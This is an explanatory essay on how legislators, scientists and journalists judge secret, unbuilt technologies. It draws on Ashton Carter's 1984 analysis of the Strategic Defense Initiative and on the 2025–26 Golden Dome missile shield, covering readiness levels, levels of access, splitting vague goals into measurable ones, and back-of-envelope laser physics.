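# How outsiders assess classified or undisclosed technologies at the concept stage

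## What outsiders can and cannot see of a secret, unfinished technology

Governments sometimes ask for money, votes or public trust for a technology that they keep secret and have not yet built. Legislators, scientists and journalists have to judge it from outside. An outside assessor is a person or body that judges a technology without building, funding or commanding it. Much of this work takes place at the concept stage, when the technology exists as proposals, calculations and laboratory parts, with no engineered system to test. A verdict is hard to reach at this stage, but it is more useful than a later one because most of the money is still unspent.

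The main cases come from American missile defence, in the 1980s and since 2025. AI raises a related problem, because a developer can train a model and use it internally without releasing or fully describing it.

### The missile-defence cases

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". His *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), an excerpt from that night's speech, describes no design and names no weapon. He conceded that the task might not be finished by the end of the century, and ordered an effort to define a research programme. That programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known to much of the public as "Star Wars". According to the editors of an online edition of the full speech, *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), the United States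 had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

The target was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 kilometres and flies in three phases. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) gives the length of each. The engines burn for three to five minutes in the boost phase. The warheads then coast through space in the midcourse phase, which takes 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and lasts less than a minute.

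Defenders care a great deal about which phase of a missile's flight they can reach. The physicist Ashton Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traced the flight of a hypothetical Soviet missile with the burn times of the American MX. Its three stages burn for 55, 55 and 60 seconds and lift it to about 200 kilometres. A small vehicle, the "bus", then carries on with ten warheads aboard. Over the next 500 seconds or so, the bus adjusts its course before releasing each warhead and also scatters decoys to draw the defence's fire. A defender who misses the booster therefore faces ten warheads and perhaps many decoys instead of one large, hot target. Hitting the booster at any moment before burnout makes all ten warheads fall far short. But the defender has less than three minutes to do so, and has to detect and strike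 the missile from space, over enemy territory.

That time limit explains the interest in directed-energy weapons, whose beams cross great distances almost instantly. Carter's list included chemical lasers in orbit, ground-based lasers with mirrors in space, x-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion, particle beams and microwave generators. He also covered kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it.

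Golden Dome is a planned missile shield to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from both major powers and smaller states. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 in *Executive Order 14186—The Iron Dome for America* (2025). Its planners intend to connect existing ground-based defences to new tracking satellites and, if affordable, to interceptors in orbit that would strike missiles during their boost phase.

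### Secrecy and immaturity

An outsider may be unable to learn whether such a system will work because the people who know are keeping it secret, or because the technology is too immature for anyone to know yet. These cases can look identical from outside, since an official may decline to comment in either one, but they call for different work. Disclosure, a leak or a good satellite photograph can reveal what is being kept secret, while an answer that nobody has yet can come only from calculation, experiment and engineering.

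The Soviet SS-18 missile of the early 1980s was secret but mature. The Soviet Union had built and deployed it, so Soviet engineers knew its burn time, whether or not they published it. Carter could tell American readers that the missile burned for five minutes, burned out at 300 to 400 kilometres and was deployed in six wings of about 50 missiles each. Outsiders can assess a weapon like this by watching tests, counting silos and checking reports against one another.

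Golden Dome's orbital interceptors are secret and immature. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* reports that Pentagon officials have named the broad parts of the system but not the numbers of satellites and interceptors. Publishing those numbers would not settle whether the interceptors will be produced. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that he would not produce them unless they turned out to be "affordable and scalable", which Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility of Space-Based Interceptors* treats as a change of tone. At the end of November, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, the Pentagon had just dropped several companies after a first milestone that tested subcomponents such as initial software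 and propulsion, and a final prototype was still to come. An assessor therefore has to work out both what the government intends and what any version of the idea would require.

A technology can also be public but immature. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, Congress asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates programme costs for legislators, to price a ship-based system for boost-phase defence. CBO declined. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*, CBO said the system was still in a "conceptual stage" and no "credible" estimate was possible. A briefing could not have helped, because there was no settled design to describe. CBO could have priced a design of its own, as it later did for Golden Dome, but the estimate would have applied only to that design.

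Carter's experience in 1984 shows that an unfinished technology can be hard to assess even without the barrier of secrecy. He had full access to classified information and to studies for the executive branch, but he still found that all the schemes for assembling a defence from the new beam weapons were "only paper concepts". Ten years earlier, he noted, analysts could examine the Safeguard missile-defence system in technical detail because engineers were already developing a well-defined design.

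Some of the information he lacked was not in any American file because it depended on future Soviet decisions. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a booster about the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. No spy could have reported whether the Soviet Union would build such a booster in response to a defence that did not exist.

### Where the concept stage ends

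Engineers use a standard scale of technology readiness levels to describe how far along a technology is. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974, with seven levels, and formal definitions followed in 1989. The present scale has nine levels. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, sets out how federal bodies should use it. The table puts the Department of Defense's level names into plainer words and marks the concept stage.

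| Level | What researchers or engineers have | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observations of the basic principles | Concept |
| 2 | A formulated idea for an application | Concept |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Concept |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory | Concept |
| 5 | Components that work in realistic conditions | Border |
| 6 | A model or prototype that works in realistic conditions | Past concept |
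| 7 | A system prototype that works in operational conditions | Past concept |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests | Past concept |
| 9 | A system that has succeeded in actual missions | Past concept |

Level 6 is the first technology readiness level with a representative system to test. Below that level, the amount of evidence decreases quickly. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes level 2 as "very speculative", with little or no experimental proof.

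NASA's aeronautics researchers have no firm rule for when fundamental research ends, but one of them told NASA's writers that it generally happens at technology readiness level 3 or 4, once a technology has moved beyond paper studies. GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before an agency starts to develop a product. Between those levels, advocates can truthfully say that the technology exists, while sceptics can point out that nobody has shown it working as a system.

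A readiness level describes one critical technology at one date, and a programme may contain technologies at very different levels. A single readiness level for Golden Dome, for example, would mean little. The United States already has ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, while Guetlein has put directed-energy weapons into a second stage due in 2035 because they are not ready, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Outsiders can usually estimate a level but cannot certify one, because a proper rating rests on test records, which only the owner of a secret programme holds. GAO adds that a rating does not measure whether a system will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals.

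Even people with access to the records can disagree about where concept work stops, and this disagreement mattered in the Geneva arms talks of the 1980s. In 1985 Soviet negotiators proposed to ban the development of space weapons, "including scientific research". American intelligence analysts examined this and later offers in the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) and concluded that the two sides used the same words for different stages. Soviet engineers built a mockup only after the state had approved a weapon for full-scale development, whereas American engineers often built one before anybody had selected a design. To Soviet negotiators, "design" meant building mockups of actual weapons to production specifications, while to Americans it generally meant much earlier research on concepts. In Soviet usage, a scientific institute made an "experimental model" to show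 that an idea was feasible, yet the Soviet side had listed such models alongside mockups among the things to ban.

By the spring of 1986 the Soviet side had dropped the wording about research and offered to permit work up to the construction of mockups. That limit came after the decision to develop a weapon in the Soviet system but could come before it in the American system, so a treaty with the same wording for both sides could have stopped SDI at an earlier stage than a comparable Soviet project. The CIA attributed most of the confusion to Soviet negotiators describing American practice in Soviet terms, and less of it to tactics. This was one government's reading of its adversary during a negotiation, but it was more than a guess about motives because the analysts tied it to particular Russian terms and the institutions that used them.

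Soviet delegates also hinted in informal conversation at a different test. They would accept basic and exploratory research but wanted to stop "purposeful" research, meaning work under military contract towards a specific weapon. Under this test, a laboratory experiment at level 3 could count as weapons development because of who funded it and why.

People still disagree about where the concept stage ends. In December 2025, Representative Betty McCollum said after a classified briefing on Golden Dome that it "is not a concept anymore; it's plans", Roll Call reported. She may well have seen detailed plans, but any untested interceptors they rely on are still at the concept stage.

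### Who assesses, and with what access

Several kinds of organisation do this work. Congress has its own agencies: CBO for costs, GAO for audits and, in Carter's day, the Office of Technology Assessment for science. They can be blunt in public about unfinished military systems. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), for example, GAO urged the Space Development Agency to be more realistic and transparent about risks. Professional societies assemble panels of volunteers, as the American Physical Society did for its 1987 study of directed-energy weapons and its 2025 report. University scientists often contribute through such panels. Research and advocacy institutes publish under their own names, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did with *Golden Dome*. The newest assessors are AI evaluators, which test models that other organisations have built.

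These groups overlap more than their names suggest. Laura Grego, a co-chair of the 2025 physics panel, also worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which then cited the panel's findings in arguing against Golden Dome. Other panel members came from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, though they served as individuals. Agreement between two outside reports can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, so it helps to check who wrote each one and what each relied on.

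What an assessor can do also depends on access, meaning what the owner allows the assessor to see, question or test. It is useful to think of a ladder with four rungs:

1. Public statements only. David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security work, asked the Golden Dome office repeatedly for briefings and got none. "So, I know nothing about what they're actually building", he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026).
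2. Briefings. Officials choose what to show and the assessor may ask questions. McCollum's subcommittee had this much in December 2025.
3. Full information. The assessor can read the classified studies and test results as well as hear about them. Carter worked at this level.
4. The right to test. The assessor runs or measures the technology itself.

At the concept stage there is no complete system, so an assessor could at most test components. By contrast, an outside tester can run a fully trained AI model as soon as its developer agrees.

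Owners of a secret technology also bargain over access to it. In late 1985 the United States proposed "open labs", under which each superpower would inspect the other's space-weapons research sites. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, would accept inspection only if it served to verify the ban he already wanted on an arms race in space.

Assessors sometimes choose to work with limited access. The *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* used only unclassified information, so the society could publish it in full. Members of Congress who accept classified briefings learn more, but classification limits what they can tell anyone, including how much they still do not know, as Roll Call's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes* (2025) describes. Before the Golden Dome briefings, the House Appropriations Committee had complained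 that members did not know "what exactly it entails" and so could not judge whether the shield was "feasible and affordable".

How much secrecy harms an assessment depends on what the owner withholds. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome Program*, Rep. Beyer's office accepts that the Pentagon may hide design details or performance specifications, but objects to its hiding the entire architecture, meaning which parts the system has and how they fit together. An analyst who knows the architecture can often put bounds on a missing specification, but one who doesn't know it cannot set those bounds and must start from the published aim. For Golden Dome, that aim is the text of Trump's order, on which CBO based its estimate.

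## Stating the goal before judging whether a technology works

An assessor who has only a published aim must make it precise before judging whether the technology can meet it. Leaders usually announce such programmes in words like "protect" and "defend", which can mean very different levels of performance, as "dangerous" can in a claim about an AI model. Goal-splitting means dividing a vague aim into separate goals, each with its own standard of success, and judging the technology against each one. For example, a missile defence might aim to keep nearly every warhead off American cities, or to save enough American missiles to strike back after an attack. A defence that met the second goal could still leave the cities open to destruction.

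Engineers split a system into components to find out whether they can build the lasers, mirrors, sensors and power sources that a design calls for. Even if they can build every part, they may not know whether the assembled system would achieve its purpose. Carter thought that people without technical training often confused building the parts with achieving the purpose. In the early 1960s American engineers showed that an interceptor could hit an incoming warhead, but twenty years later specialists still considered defences built on that method relatively inefficient. Carter expected a similar gap with beam weapons, where making a beam a million times brighter would be necessary for a successful defence but far from sufficient.

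### Carter's paper and its premise

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) commissioned Carter's paper in the spring of 1983, as Congress began to take an interest in Reagan's proposal. Carter had worked for OTA and was by then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas asked OTA to publish his findings as a background paper in time for a hearing in April 1984. OTA's board of legislators did not have to approve background papers, but many commentators took Carter's conclusions for the agency's own. Much of this history comes from *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a hostile account written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI.

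The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions", and some critics accused Carter of revealing secrets. OTA's director consulted three outside reviewers, who commended the paper and advised him to keep it in print. Warner dismissed all three as unsympathetic to strategic defence and pointed to Carter's links with the Union of Concerned Scientists. But one reviewer, Charles Townes, often advised the Defense Secretary and had led two Pentagon task forces on where to base the MX missile.

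Carter held that no verdict on whether a defence "works" is "meaningful without a clear and direct statement of the goal", a point readers can accept whatever they think of his technical claims. He complained that both supporters and sceptics often left their standards unstated. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the defence works, because "success" could mean a shield that nothing gets through, a defence of missile silos that costs less to build than to overcome, or a deployment that merely leaves the attacker uncertain.

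### Near-perfect protection of cities

Carter began with the most ambitious reading of Reagan's speech, in which a defence would take away the Soviet Union's ability to do fatal damage to American society. An engineer can't measure whether weapons are "impotent and obsolete", so Carter needed to express the goal as a number.

Carter started from a US government estimate of how many people would die immediately as more warheads exploded over American cities. Those cities had about 131 million inhabitants in the 1970 census. On this estimate, 500 warheads of half a megaton each would kill half of them, injure most of the survivors, and destroy every city and large town. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. Exploding 5 megatons over the ten largest cities could kill several million people and wound more than 10 million. Carter warned that such figures were only suggestive,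 because they were very uncertain and left out long-term and indirect effects.

Carter treated the point on this scale at which a defence becomes near-perfect as a matter of human judgement, since no calculation could determine it. For the sake of discussion, he called a defence near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. That comes to 200 half-megaton warheads, out of the 8,000 to 10,000 that the Soviet Union had at the time.

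Carter called this threshold "very generous" to the idea of perfect defence, because few people would describe 100 megatons as impotent. It is 20 times the force that could kill several million people in the ten largest cities. The generosity made a negative verdict more secure, because a defence that cannot hold an attack to 100 megatons also fails every stricter standard, and nobody can object that Carter asked too much. A positive verdict would have been much weaker, since a defence could meet the threshold and the country could still be left in ruins.

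Carter then had to judge the odds of meeting the threshold with technologies that did not yet exist. He accepted that nobody could prove they would fail. Caspar Weinberger, the Defense Secretary, had stressed this point in 1983, recalling that Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, had said the atomic bomb would never go off. Carter thought comparisons with the bomb or the Moon landings were misleading. The engineers on those projects had to work around the fixed, predictable limits of nature, whereas the designers of a missile defence face an opponent who is trying to sabotage it. The designers must prepare for every tactic because they cannot know which one the opponent will choose. A technical breakthrough might also help the attacker as much as the defender.

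Carter gave four reasons for pessimism:

- Protecting every city costs far more than protecting some military targets.
- Analysts had already found a countermeasure to every proposed defence. In general, the Soviet Union could build the countermeasures with existing technology, while the United States could not yet build the defences.
- The Soviet Union could aim its missiles at cities to do the most damage with whatever got through. It would no longer need accurate missiles for this, which would save money.
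- A missile defence would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or a bomb hidden in a ship or packing crate.

Some of these judgements are not about engineering. Carter presumed that Soviet leaders would do whatever was necessary to avoid being at their enemy's mercy. That is plausible, but it is a claim about politics. The point that nuclear weapons could also be delivered by bomber or in packing crates counts against SDI only if the goal is protection from nuclear weapons in general, rather than from ballistic missiles alone.

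Carter concluded that near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect for the public to expect or the government to base policy on. OTA's full study of missile defence reached a similar view in 1985, finding that assured survival of the population "appears impossible to achieve if the Soviets are determined to deny it" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*). An all-out attack on cities would be manageable only if the number and quality of the attacking weapons were limited. Carter sat on the study's advisory panel, so it is not wholly independent support for his conclusion.

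He also overestimated how many informed members of the defence technical community agreed with him. More than 50 scientists and engineers had studied the same problem for the Pentagon under James Fletcher. In his introduction to *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Department of Defense's summary of their work, the under secretary for research wrote that new technologies held "great promise" for eliminating the missile threat. The two conclusions are hard to compare because the under secretary did not say how many warheads could get through before the threat no longer counted as eliminated.

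### One interceptor or a hundred

Carter used a small example to show how much the goal matters. Ten warheads attack, and every interceptor hits its target.

Suppose first that the warheads are aimed at ten missile silos, which are underground launchers, and the defender wants to save just one. The attacker has to send a warhead to every silo, because any silo it skips will survive. The defender waits until the attack is under way, then picks one silo at random and protects only that one, which takes a single interceptor. Specialists call this preferential defence.

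Now suppose there are ten cities and the defender wants to save them all. The attacker can send all ten warheads to any one city, and interceptors based near one city cannot reach warheads falling on another. Since the defender does not know which city the attacker will choose, each city needs ten interceptors, or 100 in total.

| | Save one silo of ten | Save all ten cities |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors needed against 10 warheads | 1 | 100 |
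| Interceptors needed against 20 warheads | 2 | 200 |
| Extra interceptors for each extra warhead | 0.1 | 10 |

The bottom row determines the cost exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to offset each extra dollar the attacker spends. If an interceptor cost as much as a warhead, the defender would have to spend 10 cents per extra Soviet dollar to save one silo, and 10 dollars to save all the cities. An assessor could fairly call the same interceptors a bargain for protecting silos and hopeless for protecting cities.

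The example is simpler than a real defence. Real interceptors miss, which would raise both totals. Concentrating the attack on one city works only against defences that cover a limited area late in the missile's flight. A weapon that destroys missiles in their boost phase is not tied to any city, as Carter pointed out.

But protecting cities is harder than protecting silos in the boost phase too, because the defence fails if even a small fraction of the missiles gets through. The Soviet Union could choose to harden only 1 percent of its boosters against lasers, perhaps hiding which ones, and add a few that burn out too quickly for some of the beam weapons. It could try several such tactics at once on different parts of its force, and the defence would have to stop all of them. The same number of missiles getting through would matter much less to a defence intended to save a few silos.

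### The six lesser goals

Carter listed six goals that a defence could meet without being perfect. The closest to the silo example is protecting the forces that the United States would use to retaliate. Analysts widely expected that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American Minuteman ICBMs in their silos, which could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis. Shooting down some of the attacking missiles would reduce that danger. Engineers can assess much of this if someone gives them a specification. Carter noted that it makes an enormous difference whether the defence must force the Soviet Union to use five warheads on each silo or ten.

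A silo defence could meet its specification and still achieve little. If the Soviet Union built its own defence in response, that defence might shoot down the missiles the American one had saved. Bomber bases and submarine ports are also much harder to protect than silos, because they are few, valuable, easily damaged and dependent on one another.

Another goal of missile defence is to discourage small nuclear strikes on military targets. Carter imagined a war in Europe in which about ten railway lines carried Soviet supplies to the front. Without a Soviet defence, NATO might be tempted to cut the lines with ten nuclear weapons. A defence could remove this temptation by making success doubtful, and an American defence could do the same for Soviet planners considering similar strikes. Critics replied that NATO could fire ten weapons at each line or use cruise missiles, which the defence would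 not stop. They also doubted that a leader willing to use ten nuclear weapons would hesitate to use a hundred, and thought that fear of retaliation already deterred such strikes well enough.

A defence might also simply save lives. Even a modest one could reduce deaths in a nuclear war if the Soviet Union aimed at military targets and was not trying to kill civilians. But Carter observed that advocates of civil defence had long argued that protecting the population, besides being humane, would let a country take a firmer line in a crisis because it had less to lose. The number of lives a missile defence saved would therefore depend partly on what Soviet leaders thought it was for. If they thought it was meant to strengthen the American position in a crisis, they might add weapons until they could threaten as many American lives as before.

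The other three goals are:

- **Shaping the arms race.** A defence might make large Soviet land-based missiles less useful and strengthen the American position in arms talks. The Soviet Union might already have replaced those missiles before the defence was ready, however. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, thought that the defence would itself need an arms agreement, because "no defensive system will work" against unlimited growth in Soviet missiles.
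- **Responding to Soviet missile-defence work.** A strong American research programme might deter the Soviet Union from abandoning the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly restricted such defences. This would not require a working defence. Research into ways of getting past Soviet defences might serve the purpose better.
- **Stopping accidental launches and attacks by other nuclear powers.** Few Americans were discussing this goal in 1984. Carter thought that new nuclear states or terrorists were unlikely to deliver a bomb by ICBM.

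Carter regarded technical assessment as "paramount" for near-perfect defence, but wrote that purely technical issues "sometimes take a back seat" for the lesser goals. One reason is that people disagree about deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack. Robert Cooper, who directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued in 1983 that stopping even 50 percent of incoming missiles would make war more remote, because Soviet leaders could not be confident that a first strike would succeed. A physicist may be able to establish whether a defence could stop half the missiles. But someone who thinks the threat of retaliation already deters Soviet leaders could accept that figure and still see little point in the defence.

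An assessor also has to weigh side effects. For example, a defence works better against a damaged and disorganised retaliatory force than against a full first strike, so it may favour the side that attacks first and make a crisis more dangerous. Carter thought more effective defences might offset this by preventing the first strike from destroying much of its target, but he could not settle the matter by calculation.

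Separating the goals also changes which technology deserves attention. For modest goals, Carter judged that more traditional defences might be enough, such as interceptors that hit warheads in space or near the end of their flight. They carried less technical risk than boost-phase weapons, and the United States could probably deploy them sooner. Nobody yet knew whether beam weapons would match them in performance or cost. So a supporter who defended lasers as adequate for a modest goal would also have to explain why traditional defences wouldn't do.

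### Whether anyone wanted a perfect shield

Supporters of SDI accused its critics of judging it against a goal that nobody held. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), called perfection a "false standard" and wanted people to judge SDI by how far it could save lives and strengthen deterrence. Its earlier *Strategic Defense* (1984) had referred to destroying "a substantial portion" of a missile attack. If this was all that SDI's sponsors ever wanted, Carter's verdict on near-perfect defence would have been irrelevant.

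But at least one senior official had publicly endorsed the ambitious goal. On 27 March 1983, four days after Reagan's speech, Weinberger said in a television interview that the planned defences were "not designed to be partial". He wanted a defence that was "thoroughly reliable and total" and saw no reason it could not be done. Carter quoted this alongside a later letter from William Taft, the Defense Department's general counsel, about a bill in Congress that had described Reagan's policy as an attempt to save lives in time of war. Taft objected that the policy's purpose was to strengthen deterrence and so make war less likely.

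Carter thought it unclear whether Reagan meant his words literally, and did not claim that the administration wanted a perfect shield. He examined that goal because so much of the debate was about it. He concluded that the aim of SDI "remains unclear" and that there were therefore no explicit technical standards for measuring its progress.

Official publications did not settle what the goal was. In its 1984 summary of the Fletcher study, the Department of Defense gave the long-term aim as ending the ballistic missile threat, and it also described intermediate defences against "constrained threats", meaning limited attacks. The summary replaced "these nuclear weapons" in Reagan's best-known sentence with "the ballistic missile threat", placing the new words outside the quotation marks. This narrower aim excludes bombers and cruise missiles, which the study did not cover.

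One calculation in the summary suggests that Pentagon planners had not abandoned the ambitious goal. The summary illustrates why several layers of defence might be cheaper than one with an example of three layers, each letting through 10 percent of the warheads that reach it, so that 0.1 percent get through overall. In the study's largest attack, which had more than 30,000 warheads, about 30 would get through, far fewer than the 200 half-megaton warheads in Carter's threshold. The calculation was an illustration, not a requirement, and Carter warned against multiplying leakage rates in this way because the layers affect one another. But it shows that the planners were at least discussing performance at the level that SDI's supporters later called a false standard.

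A year later, the Defense Department set out four aims in its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). SDI might lead to defences that would provide a better basis for deterrence, make the strategic balance more stable, make Americans and their allies safer, and end the danger from ballistic missiles. Only the last aim implies a level of performance, and that level is very high. A sponsor could claim to have met the others with almost any defence. The department also insisted in the report that the goal "has not changed", and the Los Angeles Times reported that September that the administration had never formally departed from Reagan's description.

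The department also stressed that SDI was a research programme, meant to inform a decision on deployment in the early 1990s. Such research can succeed by showing that a defence is not feasible, so its success does not imply that the defence will work. An assessor should judge the research by whether it answers the important questions, and any proposed defence by whether it protects what it is supposed to protect.

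The criticism that Carter tested a goal nobody held is therefore wrong. It would apply to an assessor who argued only against a perfect shield and did not examine the more modest aims that Taft and others had put forward.

### When a sponsor moves to a weaker goal

Sponsors can also take advantage of goal-splitting, because with enough goals to fall back on, no evidence could count against their programme. If a defence cannot protect cities, they can say it was meant to protect silos. If it cannot protect silos cheaply, they can say it creates uncertainty, which is true of almost any deployment.

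Critics made this complaint when the Pentagon began planning a limited first stage of SDI. According to *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided that the first phase must be able to destroy at least 30 percent of incoming Soviet warheads. Against the 8,000 to 10,000 warheads in Carter's account, a defence that only met this requirement would let through 5,600 to 7,000, far too many to protect cities.

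The Heritage Foundation answered that armed forces always introduce major weapons in stages, and that each stage should have military value of its own. The SDI organisation had told Congress that phased deployment was the most reasonable way to reach the level of defence Reagan had asked for. These are fair arguments for building in stages, but they do not show that one stage leads to the next. A defence can protect a few silos cheaply by abandoning the others. That tactic is useless when the goal is to save every city. Success in the first phase would show that the interceptors and sensors worked, but would be weak evidence that a larger version could protect the population.

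The Heritage paper also switched between the two goals when it discussed cost. It estimated that the first phase would cost $12 billion to $15 billion a year for ten years, then called this "a very low price for protecting Americans from nuclear attack". The price was for a defence required to stop 30 percent of the warheads, but the benefit it described was much closer to that of a complete shield, so readers could not tell whether either version was worth the money.

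A sponsor can honestly move to a weaker goal if new evidence shows that the original is out of reach but a smaller one is still worthwhile. The sponsor should then admit that the original claim has failed and make a new case for the smaller system, including its cost and the alternatives, because people who supported a shield for cities may not support one for missile silos.

### What a fair split requires

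A fair assessor takes the goals from sponsors' own statements, cites who made them and when, and includes both the ambitious and the modest versions. When officials contradict one another, as Weinberger and Taft did, the assessor should report the disagreement and test both positions. Weinberger's large promise needs to be examined, but judging the programme without considering Taft's position would make it look more foolish than it was.

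The assessor should set a measurable standard for each goal before looking at how the technology performs. "Protect the silos" is too vague until someone specifies how many must survive, against what size of attack and at what cost to each side. Where the threshold is a matter of judgement, the assessor should explain the choice and, like Carter, favour the side that the verdict is likely to go against.

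The assessor should also say which parts of each verdict rest on engineering and which rest on beliefs about how an adversary will behave. The assessor must compare costs and benefits for the same version of the system, and should not count success at an easy goal as success at a hard one. These distinctions matter for Golden Dome because it is meant to stop very different attackers. Congress could infer very little about the shield's ability to stop a large Russian attack from evidence that it could stop a few North Korean missiles.

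## Judging a concept by physics and by its distance from the requirement

Once a goal has a measurable standard, an assessor can calculate what a weapon would have to do to meet it, then compare the answer with what researchers have achieved so far. The method has four steps:

1. Find the generic properties of the concept, meaning the features that every version must share whatever its hidden details. Every laser beam spreads as it travels, for example, and no clever design can stop it.
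2. Use these properties to derive what the goal requires, such as a certain power at a certain distance.
3. Find the best performance that anyone has demonstrated on the same measure.
4. Divide the requirement by the demonstrated performance. The result is the performance gap, which physicists usually give in powers of ten, or "orders of magnitude". A gap of two powers of ten means that performance must improve a hundredfold.

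An assessor can judge a concept by physics and by its distance from the requirement before a design exists. Carter expected the favourite weapons to change, but thought judgements based on generic properties were "sometimes telling" because those properties were likely to stay the same.

### How long a laser must stay on a missile

Carter's first worked example was a laser in orbit that burns hydrogen with fluorine to make hydrogen fluoride, whose molecules give off infrared light. He gave the laser a power of 20 megawatts and a mirror 10 metres wide. He chose this type because people discussed it most, not because he thought it was the most plausible.

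Even a perfect laser with a perfect mirror produces a beam that widens with distance. The narrowest possible angle, in radians, is about 1.2 times the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the mirror. An angle of one microradian, a millionth of a radian, widens the beam by one metre for every 1,000 kilometres it travels. The wavelength here is 2.7 micrometres (millionths of a metre), and Carter took 2,000 kilometres as the average distance to a missile. The rest is arithmetic:

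1. The beam spreads at an angle of 1.2 × 2.7 ÷ 10, or about 0.32 microradians.
2. Over 2,000 kilometres it widens to a spot about 0.65 metres across, with an area of about 3,300 square centimetres.
3. If the light falls evenly on that spot, 20 megawatts delivers about 6 kilowatts to each square centimetre.
4. A missile built with a little care can absorb about 10 kilojoules per square centimetre before it fails. One kilowatt delivers one kilojoule per second, so the laser must stay on the missile for 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 seconds.

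The whole calculation fits on one line:

dwell time = (π/4) × hardness × (1.2 × wavelength × range ÷ mirror width)² ÷ power

The time the laser needs rises with the square of the range and falls with the square of the mirror's width, because both determine the area of the spot. Doubling the range to 4,000 kilometres doubles the spot's width and raises the time to 6.6 seconds. A mirror twice as wide would cut the time to a quarter.

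The spread of the beam is much more certain than the hardness of the missiles. It follows from the laws of optics, so no secret design could avoid it. Carter also favoured the laser by assuming perfect optics and a steady beam. He thought hardness estimates for future missiles were probably right to within a factor of two or three, but those for existing Soviet missiles only to within a factor of ten. Some existing missiles might fail at 1 kilojoule per square centimetre or less.

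### From one missile to a fleet of satellites

Carter allowed about 30 seconds after launch for the defence to confirm the warning and for the missile to climb to where the beam could reach it. If the missile burned for three minutes, like the American MX, that left 150 seconds to destroy it. At 1.7 seconds per missile, one laser could destroy at most 90, even if it switched targets instantly. Stopping all 1,400 Soviet ICBMs launched at once would take about 15 lasers within range.

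Most of the satellites would be too far from the Soviet missile fields, however, because a satellite in low orbit keeps moving round the Earth. Carter calculated that the defence needed 32 orbital positions to keep at least one within 4,000 kilometres of every Soviet missile field. Only about three of the 32 would be near the Soviet Union at any moment. The United States would therefore have to launch nearly 11 lasers for each one that took part in the battle, or about 160 in total.

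Carter then changed his assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Missiles burn slowly, like the SS-18 | 90 |
| The Soviet Union has 2,800 missiles | 320 |
| All 1,400 missiles stand in one region | 500 |
| Missiles can absorb 60 kilojoules per square centimetre | 960 |
| Missiles burn out in under a minute | 800 to 1,600 |
| Lasers are 100 times brighter (80 megawatts, 50-metre mirror) | 20 to 30 |

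He warned readers not to attach significance to the precise numbers, but how much they change is useful. By building faster-burning missiles, the Soviet Union could make the required American fleet five or ten times larger, so the opponent partly controls the requirement.

Carter concluded that the United States would need lasers considerably brighter than his first example to keep the fleet to about a hundred satellites against hardened missiles. A laser is brighter when its beam is more powerful or narrower. The 80-megawatt version would be about ten million times brighter than the carbon dioxide laser on the Air Force's Airborne Laser Laboratory, an experimental aircraft. Carter saw no fundamental technical reason why engineers could not build such a laser.

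Fuel was a separate problem. Even near the theoretical limit of efficiency, a hydrogen fluoride laser would use more than a kilogram of chemicals for each megajoule of light. Carter allowed about 300 megajoules per missile, so destroying 1,000 missiles would take 300,000 kilograms of chemicals within range, and perhaps 10 million kilograms in orbit. The space shuttle could carry about 15,000 kilograms to those orbits, so launching the fuel alone would take about 670 flights. His total implies that only one satellite in 33 is within range, which is consistent with missiles crowded into one region. With his usual figure of one in 11, the fuel would still take more than 200 flights.

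Generic properties can also set an upper limit on the performance of a device whose details are secret. American laboratories were studying an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and the government had classified its wavelength and projected power. Carter assumed a round figure of one nanometre for the wavelength. Since mirrors cannot steer x-rays into a beam, the laser has to send them out along thin rods placed around the bomb, and the shape of a rod limits how narrow the beam can be. For a rod 5 metres long, the smallest possible spread is about 20 microradians. At most a few percent of the bomb's energy would enter the beam.

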